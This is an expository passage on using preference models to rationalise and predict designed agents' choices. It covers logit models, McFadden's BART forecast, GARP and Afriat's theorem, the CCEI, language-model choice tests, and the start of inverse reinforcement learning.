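# Using preference models to rationalise and to predict the behaviour of designed agents

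## What it means to rationalise a choice and to predict one

A preference model uses a ranking of the options, or of their outcomes, to explain or predict choices. Economists and psychologists developed such models for people, mostly shoppers, commuters and laboratory volunteers. Researchers now also fit them to designed agents, which are artificial systems programmed or trained to select actions. Examples include a program that plays Go and software that orders parts for a factory.

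A preference model can rationalise choices or predict them. To rationalise a set of choices is to show that at least one preference ranking or utility function would make those choices the best available. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher.) To predict is to assign probabilities to choices that were not used to fit the model. A model can rationalise everything an agent has done so far and still leave its next choice undetermined. People easily confuse the two because a good account of why somebody chose as they did feels like knowledge of what they will do next, and sometimes it is.

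### One purchasing agent and three offers

A factory uses a purchasing agent, software that picks a supplier whenever stock runs low. Supplier A charges 10 and delivers in 2 days, while supplier B charges 8 and delivers in 5 days. The agent repeatedly picks A.

The obvious explanation is that the agent puts a value on speed. Let v be the value of one saved day, in the same units as cost, and let the utility of an offer be

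V = −(cost + v × days)

A then scores −(10 + 2v) and B scores −(8 + 5v). A scores higher whenever v is greater than 2/3, so any such v rationalises the whole record.

Now supplier C offers delivery in 2 days at a cost of 15. C costs 7 more than B and saves 3 days, so the agent should choose it only if v, the value of a day saved, is more than about 2.33. The past orders don't show whether it is, since v = 1 and v = 3 both rationalise all of them, yet the agent should stay with B if v = 1 and switch to C if v = 3. A thousand more choices between A and B would not help, because each would only show again that v exceeds 0.67. But if a supplier offered two-day delivery for 12, the agent's choice between that offer and B would show whether v is above or below 1.33.

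The model makes one firm forecast, that the agent will never take C when A is available, because C costs more and arrives no sooner. This holds whatever value the agent places on a day's delay, but it assumes that only cost and delivery time matter. If the utility function could rank the three offers in any order, a preference for A over B would be compatible with C being first, second or last. The model's predictive power comes from its assumed form, a single price per day that applies to every offer, and very little comes from the fact that past choices can be rationalised.

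Held-out prediction is an easier test than transfer. In held-out prediction, an analyst forecasts choices that were left out of the fitting but are of the same kind as the fitted ones, for example by estimating v from the orders of January to June and then forecasting July's. In transfer, the analyst forecasts behaviour in a different kind of task from the one that supplied the preferences, for example by using v to forecast whether the same agent would pay for overtime in the warehouse. Transfer works here only if the agent trades money for time in the warehouse at about the same rate as when it chooses suppliers, and the ordering record does not guarantee that it does.

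The v in the example is a revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from choices. Such a preference has the great advantage that the agent had to act on it, but the record contains only the offers the agent happened to receive, and the features of those offers are often correlated. If every fast supplier has also been large and reputable, we cannot separate the value of speed from the value of reputation, however many such purchases we record. When the agent takes a series of actions instead of making single choices, researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the actions.

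A stated preference is one that the agent reports when asked, without having to act on it. An analyst could ask a purchasing agent built on a language model how much it would pay for delivery a day sooner, or could show it hypothetical pairs of offers. With hypothetical pairs, the analyst can vary price, speed and reputation independently and include offers that no supplier has ever made. But the agent gains or loses nothing by its answer, so the answer may have little to do with what it would order.

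### From a ranking to a probability

Suppose a day is in fact worth 1. Then A scores −12 and B scores −13, so A is the reasonable choice. If we used this ranking alone as a prediction, it would give A a probability of 1, and a single order to B would refute it. Real agents sometimes choose a lower-ranked option because prices in the data feed are out of date, the stockroom is full that week, or the software picks its output partly at random. To turn the ranking into a probability, the analyst has to add a model of error that specifies how often choices depart from the ranking and which departures are more likely.

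A preference model with a random term, which therefore yields choice probabilities, is a random utility model. Its commonest form is the logit:

P(i) = exp(β × V(i)) / Σ exp(β × V(k))

The sum runs over all the options. β is the choice precision, which sets how reliably the modelled agent takes the option it values most. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. With a day worth 1 and a precision of 1, the agent picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The same agent would pick C over B with probability 0.02, since C scores −17. Under the logit, large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which is a substantive assumption and can be wrong.

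Even with a random term, a model can fit past choices without predicting future ones. Suppose the agent chose A over B in 73 of 100 orders. Setting the value of a day, v, to 1 and the precision to 1 fits that record. Setting v to 3 and the precision to one seventh fits it equally well, because A's lead over B rises from 1 point to 7 and the lead multiplied by the precision is still 1. More orders between A and B could not distinguish the two fits, but they give different predictions for a choice between C and B. The probability of choosing C is 0.02 under the first fit and 0.57 under the second.

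Analysts have also disagreed about what the random term stands for. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who introduced a forerunner of the model in 1927, used it to represent the noise in a person's perception of each of two stimuli being compared. Economists usually attribute the randomness to differences in taste, experience and information that they cannot observe. If unrecorded stock levels cause the purchasing agent's stray orders to B, an analyst can forecast better by recording them, but if a random number generator causes the stray orders, no one can improve on 0.73.

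Accuracy and log loss are two common measures for scoring forecasts. Accuracy is the share of choices in which the agent took the option the model rated likeliest. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the agent actually took, and lower is better. In the earlier example, 73 of the 100 orders went to A. A model that gives A a probability of 0.73 every time and a model that gives it 0.99 every time both have an accuracy of 73%, but their log losses are about 0.58 and 1.25. Giving each option a probability of 0.5 results in a log loss of 0.69, so the overconfident model does worse than a coin toss. A model that gave B a probability of zero would have an infinite log loss after the first order to B. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because the rule "always A" gets 73% too, without involving any preferences.

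### Tests of consistency and forecasts of demand

In economics, rationalising choices and predicting them grew into two traditions. In the first, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, economists test whether any stable ranking could have produced a set of choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes the mathematical results behind this tradition, due to Houthakker and Afriat among others, which establish when a binary preference relation can represent a pattern of choices. Afriat's theorem does this for purchases under a budget. An analyst can use such a test to check whether the recorded purchases are consistent, but it gives no probability for the next purchase.

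Without some such test, almost any choice can be rationalised. McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish translation of his Nobel lecture, calls the classical theory of the consumer practically tautological up to a point, and illustrates this with a 1912 textbook by Frank Taussig. Taussig conceded that people sometimes buy foolish things, but maintained that they at least have a wish to satisfy at that moment, so no purchase could count against a theory of this kind.

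Daniel McFadden's work belongs to the forecasting tradition. In 1965 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked him for help with her data on how the California highway department chose freeway routes. He wanted a model that would predict the probability of each route from measured attributes such as its construction cost, its length and the parkland it would take up. He arrived at the logit formula above, with the precision absorbed into the weights on the attributes. McFadden drew on the psychologist Duncan Luce, who had assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available, and he showed which distribution of the random term this assumption requires.

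McFadden and Marcel Richter worked out a consistency test for probabilities too. The test uses finite lists of events of the form "the agent picks this option from that set". Choice probabilities are compatible with random utility maximisation if and only if, for every such list, the probabilities of the events add up to no more than the largest number of those events that a single ranking could produce. Suppose the purchasing agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.8. A single ranking can produce at most two of these three events, but the probabilities add up to 2.4, so no random utility model fits, however large its random term. An agent whose probabilities pass the test may still be hard to forecast, because many mixtures of rankings can produce the same probabilities.

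McFadden wanted to know whether his model could forecast demand for a form of transport that did not yet exist. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco, was about to open. His group collected data on people's journeys in 1972, fitted the model to choices made before BART was available, and computed what the same people would do once the train was among their options. In 1975, with BART running, the group went back to them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, gives the results for journeys to work:

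| Way of travelling | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15%. Planners based it loosely on a gravity model, in which the flow of travellers between two zones is proportional to the size of the zones and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. The model has no variables for the travellers' characteristics.

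Like supplier C, the train was an option absent from the data, and the forecast came within a tenth of a percentage point of the actual share. This was partly luck, because the standard error on the 6.3% was 2.5 points and a share of 4% or 8% would have been no surprise, as McFadden acknowledges in the lecture. In the later article, he says the group was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus once they had the train. He adds that forecasters have since learned to do much better with new products by asking people what they would choose in well-structured hypothetical settings, which supports using stated preferences, at least as a supplement.

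The match is also much closer for the total than for individuals. The lecture groups the forecast probabilities by what each of the 631 people in the sample did. For the 39 who took BART, the model's BART probabilities add up to 11.2, an average of 0.29 each, against 0.04 for people who drove alone. The model did separate likely riders from unlikely ones, but nearly 29 of the 40 riders it implied came from small probabilities spread over people who travelled some other way. This is good enough for a transport planner, who needs the total, but not for someone who wants to know what one particular agent will do on one particular occasion.

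The success of McFadden's models did not make rail forecasts reliable in general. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART's own initial forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about double the actual 131,400. The writer knew of few later forecasts for other cities that came close to the actual counts, although McFadden's models were available in the published literature.

### Whether a preference is a mental state

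"The agent prefers A" could mean that something inside the agent favours A, or merely that the agent picks A. Philosophers and economists disagree about which it should mean. On the mental-state reading, common among philosophers, to prefer A is to like it more, to desire it more strongly or to judge it better all things considered. On the behavioural reading, common among economists, a preference summarises what the agent chooses or would choose, and utilities summarise its preferences.

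Thoma describes the advantages of both readings. The behavioural reading applies to many kinds of choosers and ways of choosing. People choose by habit, by impulse and by long deliberation, and researchers have usefully applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If the choices are consistent, the same mathematics applies whatever produced them, and it can be used for prediction. The mental-state reading may be able to explain why an agent chose as it did. If "prefers A" only means "picks A", as the behavioural reading has it, then the preference cannot be why the agent picked A.

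Thoma sides with the economists because of how detailed a model's outcomes have to be. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. In a model whose only outcomes are "coffee" and "tea", these choices are inconsistent. They become consistent if the outcomes are "coffee on an ordinary day" and "tea on a day with an important meeting", and in practice a model needs many such details. Thoma argues that nobody needs to form an attitude to anything so specific before choosing a drink. Two broad attitudes explain her choices: she likes the taste of coffee, and she wants steady nerves for meetings. One can infer these attitudes from a pattern of choices without assuming that the detailed preferences exist in anyone's head.

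Her observation also matters for forecasting. Suppose the purchasing agent sometimes orders from B, but only when the stockroom is full. Adding stock levels to the description of the outcomes makes its choices consistent again. But if an analyst keeps adding details, every order ends up with its own outcome. Any record can then be rationalised, and no past order helps predict a future one. The value the agent places on a saved day has implications for a new offer such as C, while the preference for A over B alone has none.

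Thoma's case against detailed mental preferences rests largely on how people choose, and some machines choose differently. A purchasing program that computes V for every offer and takes the highest contains a number for each fully described option, and that number causes the choice. For such a program, the mental-state reading is true in at least a functional sense. A trained network may choose as if it computed V without containing any such numbers. The readings also differ on whether a single choice can be a mistake. If preference just is choice, the agent cannot pick the wrong supplier by its own standards on a given day, and the only fault an observer can find is inconsistency across choices. An observer can say that the agent valued a day at 3 and ordered from B by mistake only if that value exists apart from the order, either in the mechanism or in the designer's specification.

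Daniel Dennett used the vocabulary of belief and desire primarily for prediction. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour can, at least sometimes, be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. To take the intentional stance is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes Dennett's view that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not they really have beliefs, because this strategy works on them. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, notes that the intentional stance is good for predicting who will win a game against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go. Predicting AlphaZero's next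 move this way is much harder, since a player who could work out its best move would play as well as it does.

Armstrong mainly argues that people take such a stance for different purposes. Dennett's purpose is to predict. Somebody who wants to satisfy an agent's preferences has to find out what they are, and successful prediction does not settle that. The logit shows why. Reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The purchasing agent that wants cheap, quick deliveries and is fairly good at getting them therefore has the same choice probabilities as one that wants expensive, slow deliveries and is equally bad at getting those, so no forecast about orders can distinguish the two.

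The same problem arises in less extreme form with models that researchers use. In the logit model, adding option C to A and B leaves the ratio of A's probability to B's unchanged. But when C resembles A and is worse, adding it often makes people more likely to choose A over B. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz compares two accounts of this effect that she has adjusted to be mathematically identical. In one, adapted from Howes and colleagues, the agent has fixed, orderly values but only noisy access to them, so seeing A beat C is a hint that A is good. In the other, adapted from Icard, there are no orderly values behind the noise, and the preference is the disposition to produce noisy samples. Icard compares this to a Galton box, a board of pegs through which balls fall into a bell curve although no part of the board encodes the curve. The two accounts predict the same choices,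 but they differ on which part of the agent is its preference, and so on whether its preferences stayed constant while its choices shifted.

An analyst can often predict a designed agent's behaviour from its design instead. Dennett called this the design stance, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains as ignoring an object's physical details and predicting that it will behave as it was designed to. Suppose the purchasing agent's code assigns no value to a day and contains only the rule "take the cheapest supplier that delivers within three days, if there is one". Anyone who has read the rule knows that the agent will take C over B, and would do so even if C cost 500. The rule also picks a three-day supplier at 9 over A. An analyst fitting v would need a value above 2.33 to explain the choice of C and below 1 to explain the choice of the three-day supplier, so no fixed value per day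 fits both. A utility function with a large enough penalty for delivery after the third day would still rationalise all these choices, but the orders of A over B would have given the analyst little reason to think of it.

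## What a test of consistent choice can establish

Economists usually look for inconsistency in how an agent spends a budget. The agent has a fixed sum to spend and decides how much of each good to buy at given prices. We learn more from such a purchase than from a choice between suppliers A and B, because the agent passed over every other combination of goods it could have afforded. Suppose the factory's purchasing agent, instead of picking suppliers, now divides a daily budget of 10 between steel and aluminium, whose prices change from day to day.

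### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The quantities the agent buys on one day make up a bundle. If the agent buys bundle x on a day when bundle y would have cost no more, it directly reveals a preference for x over y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, since the agent could have bought y and had money left over. An agent that reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z also reveals one for x over z.

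The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles in these preferences. If an agent reveals a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain of choices, it must not directly reveal a strict preference for y over x.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give the standard statement of Afriat's theorem. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when a well-behaved utility function rationalises it. Well-behaved means that the function is continuous, that more of the goods is better, and that it is concave, so further units add no more utility than earlier ones did. Both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers U and λ, one pair for each day and every λ positive, that satisfy the Afriat inequalities for all pairs of days i and j:

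U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j × p_j·(x_i − x_j)

Here x_i is the bundle the agent bought on day i, and p_j·(x_i − x_j) is how much more that bundle would have cost than bundle j at day j's prices. U_i is the utility of bundle i, and λ_j is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the agent on day j. If bundle i would have cost 3 less than the bundle the agent bought on day j, its utility has to be lower by at least 3λ_j, or the agent missed a bargain. A computer can check quickly whether suitable numbers exist. If they do, they supply a utility function:

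u(x) = the smallest, over all days j, of U_j + λ_j × p_j·(x − x_j)

The requirement that the utility function be "well-behaved" matters because a function that gives every bundle the same utility would make any purchase optimal. Economists exclude such functions by requiring that every bundle have a better one close to it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, a proposal for using theorems of this kind to evaluate and train language models, notes that if any function meeting this requirement rationalises the purchases, a continuous, monotone and concave one does too. A finite record of such purchases therefore cannot show that an agent's utility function is not concave.

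### A contradiction and its size

On Monday steel costs 1 and aluminium costs 2. The agent buys 2 units of steel and 4 of aluminium, written (2, 4), and spends 10. On Tuesday steel costs 2 and aluminium costs 1, and it buys (4, 2), again for 10. On each day the other day's bundle would have cost only 8, so the agent has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other.

The Afriat inequalities for the two days are U_T ≤ U_M − 2λ_M and U_M ≤ U_T − 2λ_T. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_M + λ_T), which is impossible if both λs are positive. So no well-behaved utility function rationalises these purchases.

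A pass-or-fail test can fail an agent over one inconsistent purchase in a thousand, so analysts often also report the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. They multiply each day's budget by a factor e between 0 and 1, then check which other bundles the agent could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the reduced budget is 10e, which stops exceeding the other bundle's cost of 8 when e falls to 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8.

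Many empirical papers would interpret this as the agent wasting 20% of its money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that calling this waste requires saying what the agent could have had for less. It cannot be utility, since no utility function fits the purchases. If the agent wanted both bundles, it could have bought each on the other day and paid 16 instead of 20. That saves 20%, but only because the example is symmetrical, and Echenique constructs two purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 for which the same swap saves 35%. He recommends a more careful wording that he credits to Polisson and Quah: for some utility function, the agent could not have bought a better bundle on any day while spending 20% less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on similar grounds and finds no difficulty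 in interpreting it.

The CCEI can fail to show how consistently a consumer follows one set of tastes, which matters a great deal to a forecaster. Echenique imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who share the same two sets of tastes. Over ten periods, Alice follows one set nine times, while Bob alternates between them. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. A forecast based on Alice's usual tastes would be right nine times out of ten for Alice, but only half the time for Bob. Anyone who noticed that Bob alternates could forecast his purchases perfectly, although no single utility function rationalises them.

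Exact ties cause a smaller problem. If a contradiction depends on a bundle that would have cost exactly the agent's budget, shrinking the budget even slightly removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1 even though the purchases violate GARP. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero when the analyst draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the agent responds only to the current budget and spends all of it.

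### A consistent record and the forecast it allows

Suppose that at the same prices the agent buys (4, 3) on Monday and (3, 4) on Tuesday. It still spends 10 each day, but each bundle would have cost 11 on the other day, more than the agent had. The purchases therefore reveal no preference between the two bundles and satisfy GARP.

On Wednesday both metals cost 1 and the agent has 8 to spend, so if it buys s units of steel it buys 8 − s of aluminium. The earlier bundles would each cost 7 on Wednesday, so whatever the agent buys for 8, it reveals a strict preference for that bundle over both of them. Its choices are inconsistent if it could have afforded Wednesday's bundle on Monday or Tuesday. At Monday's prices the bundle costs s + 2(8 − s), or 16 − s, which is more than 10 only if s is below 6. At Tuesday's prices it costs 8 + s, which is more than 10 only if s is above 2. To be consistent,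 the agent must therefore buy more than 2 but less than 6 units of steel. This range covers half the budget line, and GARP does not restrict where in it the purchase will fall.

Utility functions that rationalise Monday and Tuesday perfectly can predict different purchases on Wednesday. The Afriat numbers now have to satisfy U_T ≤ U_M + λ_M and U_M ≤ U_T + λ_T. Setting both utilities to 0 satisfies these with any positive λs, so any such choice gives one of these functions. The utility of Wednesday's bundle is then the smaller of λ_M(6 − s) and λ_T(s − 2), which is greatest where the two are equal. If both λs are 1, the predicted purchase is 4 units of steel. If λ_M is 3 and λ_T is 1, it is 5. Other ratios give every other amount between 2 and 6.

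More purchases can narrow the range, but without further assumptions no number of them guarantees a good forecast. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) attributes this result to Beigman and Vohra, who treated forecasting as a statistical learning problem. An analyst sees purchases at randomly drawn prices and budgets, and has to forecast purchases at new draws from the same distribution. If the analyst knows only that the utility function is monotone and concave, no finite number of purchases guarantees a given error rate. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (2014) explains, in terms of Afriat's theorem, that forecasting requires a narrower class of utility functions than all those that could rationalise purchases.

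With a narrower class of utility functions, the number of purchases needed becomes finite and can be small. Balcan and colleagues study linear utility, in which every unit of a good is worth the same amount. They prove that the number of purchases grows in proportion to d/ε, where d is the number of goods and ε is the error rate, so halving the error takes twice as many purchases. For goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as bicycle frames and wheels, a constant number is enough however many goods there are, because a single purchase reveals the proportions. An engineer who wrote a linear objective into a purchasing program knows that it belongs to the linear class, but an outsider cannot infer this from the program passing GARP.

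### How often a random chooser passes

Passing a test is evidence that an agent pursues a goal only if an agent without one would probably have failed. The power of a test is the probability that an agent without a goal fails it. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual benchmark, random choice, to Becker and Bronars. Becker considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines in 1962, and Bronars examined in 1987 how often a test would detect violations if every affordable division of the money were equally likely.

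A random chooser would usually pass the test on the Monday and Tuesday budgets. It contradicts itself only if it buys less than 3⅓ units of steel on Monday and less than 3⅓ units of aluminium on Tuesday. Each happens a third of the time, so a random chooser fails with probability 1/9. Since eight out of nine random choosers pass, the consistent record of (4, 3) and (3, 4) is hardly evidence that the agent isn't choosing at random.

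Experimenters raise the test's power by setting more budgets and making them cross. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which applied GARP to a language model's choices, reports that 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed on its budgets. It also uses a measure by Reinhard Selten, the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of random choosers who would. A high score means that the subjects met a demanding standard. Selten called the measure "predictive success", although it involves no forecast of a new choice.

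The test's power falls quickly as the number of goods grows. In Crawford and Tian's example with two budgets, random choices satisfy GARP 82% of the time with two goods and about 95% of the time with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks at least exponentially with the number of goods. Their proof assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that prices keep varying across goods.

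The steel and aluminium budgets show why. If the agent split its money evenly on Tuesday, it would buy (2.5, 5), which would have cost 12.5 on Monday. Tuesday's bundle would have been affordable on Monday only if the agent spent at least two thirds of Tuesday's money on steel, the metal that was cheaper on Monday. A random chooser does this one time in three. Now suppose there are ten materials, five priced like steel and five like aluminium. A random chooser's money tends to spread over all ten, so the five that were cheaper on Monday get at least two thirds of it only about one time in seven. A contradiction also requires the equivalent skew on Monday, so about 98% of random choosers pass the test.

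Extra purchases make the test harder for random choosers to pass, but a few extra goods can offset this. Crawford and Tian ran simulations with prices that vary about as much as those in the shopping records of 2,100 households around Denver. They found that 95% of random choosers pass a test of 10 purchases once there are 11 goods, a test of 20 purchases once there are 15, and a test of 50 purchases once there are 20. They also tried an adaptive design, in which the experimenter sets each new budget so that the agent can just afford its previous bundle. With 10 goods and 20 purchases, 97% of random choosers passed the adaptive test, compared with 77% when the experimenter drew each budget independently. The adaptive design can do worse because one extreme price can move the next budget so far that it hardly crosses the others.

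The test regains some of its power if the analyst assumes more about the agent. For example, the analyst might assume that how the agent divides its money among metals does not depend on what it buys elsewhere, and likewise for other groups of goods. The agent's purchases must then be consistent within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, 99.96% of random choosers pass ordinary GARP, but if the goods form six groups of four, at most 7% pass the stricter test. An agent that fails the stricter test may still have a utility function, but not one that divides into these groups.

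An agent can also lack a goal without choosing at random. Consider a program that always spends 40% of its budget on steel and 60% on aluminium. It never compares bundles, yet it passes GARP on any number of budgets because it buys exactly what would maximise steel^0.4 × aluminium^0.6. That utility function also predicts all its purchases correctly. Even the most powerful test of GARP could not reveal that the program lacks a goal, but forecasting its purchases does not require knowing this.

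### Forecasting with consistency built in

Consistency alone leaves a wide range of possible purchases, but it could still help a forecasting method that has another way of picking a point within that range. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, tried this with Amazon's Chronos-2 model. It was trained on a large collection of time series and forecasts new ones without further training.

Aguiar and Kashaev first simulated 50,000 agents, each making 50 purchases of three goods with a budget of 100. For each purchase, the program drew random divisions of the budget until it found one that kept the agent's whole history consistent with GARP. The agents therefore had only consistency in common, not a utility function. Aguiar and Kashaev then fine-tuned Chronos-2 on 40,000 of these histories and used the rest for validation. They trained a small set of added parameters and left the model's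 original ones unchanged.

They then tested it on 154 people from an earlier laboratory experiment, who had each made 50 such choices among three goods. The model received a person's first 35 choices and the prices for the later ones, and forecast up to 15 of those later choices. This is held-out prediction in the sense used above, although the model was not fine-tuned on data from any of the 154 people. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 choices, and the mean CCEI was 0.870. An analyst using GARP alone, as in the steel example, could have derived a range of permitted purchases only for people whose earlier choices were consistent.

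The table gives the average distance between the forecast bundle and the actual one, measured in units of the goods, so lower is better.

| Choices forecast | Random affordable bundle | Chronos-2 without fine-tuning | Chronos-2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error by 31% for a single choice and by 17 to 18% over longer stretches. The 31% figure is based on one choice per person, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide.

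Aguiar and Kashaev's results establish that fine-tuning on consistent synthetic data can help, but they leave unclear how much of the improvement, if any, comes from the consistency. The simulated agents also spent exactly 100 on three goods at prices that varied widely, and the original model may have had little training on data of that kind. Fine-tuning on data from agents who spend the whole budget at random, with no GARP check, would show how much the model gains from the budget alone. Aguiar and Kashaev report no such comparison, nor any forecast from a utility function fitted to each person.

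The model's forecasts were more accurate for more consistent people. Over ten choices, the correlation between CCEI and forecast accuracy was 0.456. Accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast, averaged 0.723 for the 20 people who satisfied GARP and 0.688 for the others, a modest difference. Fine-tuning made the forecasts worse for 33 of the 154 people. Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that the CCEI is not a reliable way to decide whom to use the model on.

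Andrews proposes changing the agent instead of the forecaster. An engineer would give a language model a role and a series of invented budgets, compute the CCEI of its answers, and use 1 − CCEI as a penalty during training. The penalty depends only on the model's answers, so nobody has to label any of them as right. Andrews would also word the same budget in several ways, so that an answer that changes with the wording can count as a contradiction. Because GARP is both necessary and sufficient, a model whose answers satisfy it has met everything that utility maximisation requires of those answers.

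Andrews supports the proposal with proofs but reports no training run, so whether it would make a model easier to predict is an open question. He stresses that a coherent model could have any objective, including a terrible one. The penalty would also be zero for the program that always spends 40% of its budget on steel, and a language model could learn a similar rule for dividing budgets without becoming more consistent in other decisions.

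### An agent that may misread the menu

All these tests assume that the agent knows which options it has. A language model asked to choose from a list may overlook an item, or recommend something that was never on it. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, work out when a preference can still explain such recommendations.

In the model, the agent receives a menu S, reads it as a possibly different menu I(S), and recommends whatever it ranks highest in I(S). The user sees only the menu and the recommendation. Misreading is restricted in one way: if S is part of T, then I(S) is part of I(T), so adding options to a menu never removes any from the menu as the agent reads it. Without a restriction like this, any set of recommendations would be possible, since the agent could read every menu as containing only the option it recommends.

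The restriction lets an observer infer preferences from pairs of menus. Suppose the agent recommends B from a small menu and A from a larger one that contains it. The agent must have read B as available on the small menu, and therefore on the larger one too. Since it recommended A there, it prefers A to B. Kops and Tsakas prove that a preference and a way of reading menus can rationalise all the recommendations exactly when preferences inferred this way never form a cycle, a condition they call No Shifted Cycles.

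With the three suppliers from before, the agent might recommend A when A is the only one on the menu, B from a menu of A and B, and A from a menu of all three. Its switch to B when B is added implies that it prefers B to A, but its switch back to A when the third supplier is added implies the opposite. No misreading that respects the restriction can explain these choices.

But an agent that passes the test may have preferences unlike the user's. Say the factory ranks A above B and B above C, and the agent mistakes C's listing for B's. It recommends A whenever A is on the menu and B otherwise, even when C is the only supplier listed. These recommendations satisfy No Shifted Cycles. They imply that the agent prefers A to B, but not where it ranks C, which it has never read as available. Whenever the menu lists more than one supplier, the agent recommends the one the factory wants. But if it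 ranks C first and an engineer corrects the misreading, it will start recommending C from every menu that includes it, which the factory could not have predicted from its past recommendations.

Kops and Tsakas show that a stricter condition removes the ambiguity. If I(S) is part of I(T) only when S is part of T, the agent can at most have swapped the options' identities. The user can then work out which option was swapped for which from the menus with a single option, recover the whole ranking from the other recommendations, and compare it with their own.

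An agent that shares the user's ranking can still give bad recommendations. Suppose it ranks A above B above C, as the factory does, but misreads A as B, B as C and C as A. When offered A and B, it reads them as B and C and recommends B, the worse of the two. When offered B and C, it reads them as C and A and recommends A, which is not on the menu. It recommends an option that isn't on the menu for four of the seven possible menus, counting those with only one option.

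To rule this out, Kops and Tsakas also require that reading a menu a second time changes nothing, which leaves only agents that read every menu correctly. These are exactly the agents that satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an agent that ever picks x when y is on the menu never picks y when x is on the menu. A full check requires the agent's recommendation from every possible menu, and with ten suppliers there are 1,023 menus. The model also assumes the agent always gives the same answer to the same menu. Kops and Tsakas leave agents that answer partly at random to later work.

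## What a series of actions can reveal about a reward function

So far every choice has been independent, so the metal the agent bought on Monday did not affect what it could buy on Tuesday. But for many designed agents, each action changes the situation in which they choose next. An order for steel costs money today and fills the stockroom tomorrow, so to explain the order, an observer has to consider what the agent stood to gain from it later. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

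### From a reward to a policy

A model of a sequential task has states, the situations the agent can be in, and actions, the things it can do there. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. The reward function gives a number for each step, and a reward is multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step the agent waits for it. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

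Suppose the purchasing agent finds the stockroom either stocked or empty each morning, and then either orders steel or waits. An order arrives overnight and the factory uses it up the next day, so the room is stocked tomorrow only if the agent orders today. A stocked day is worth 3 to the agent, an empty day is worth 0, an order costs 1, and γ is 0.5. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

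Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, and E averages over the possible next states. Ordering is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 more than waiting, whatever is in the stockroom today, so the agent should order every morning.

Reinforcement learning goes from a reward to a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward. The observer sees the orders, knows how the stockroom works, and looks for a reward that would have produced those orders. To do this, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into a policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common models. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q. A Boltzmann-rational agent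 follows the logit, with Q in place of the utility of an option. An agent that maximises causal entropy maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

### Why a reward of zero explains everything

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in 2000. As Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy is optimal and that the reward depends only on the state. The observer then needs a reward under which no other action would have been better in any state. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes this condition as a set of linear inequalities. He states it for costs, and for rewards it becomes

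(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward of each state, and multiplying it by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the expected total discounted reward from each state onwards under the observed policy. P_π contains the probabilities of the next state under that policy, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities when the agent takes action a. The inequality therefore compares the discounted reward expected from the next state onwards after the agent's own action with that expected after a.

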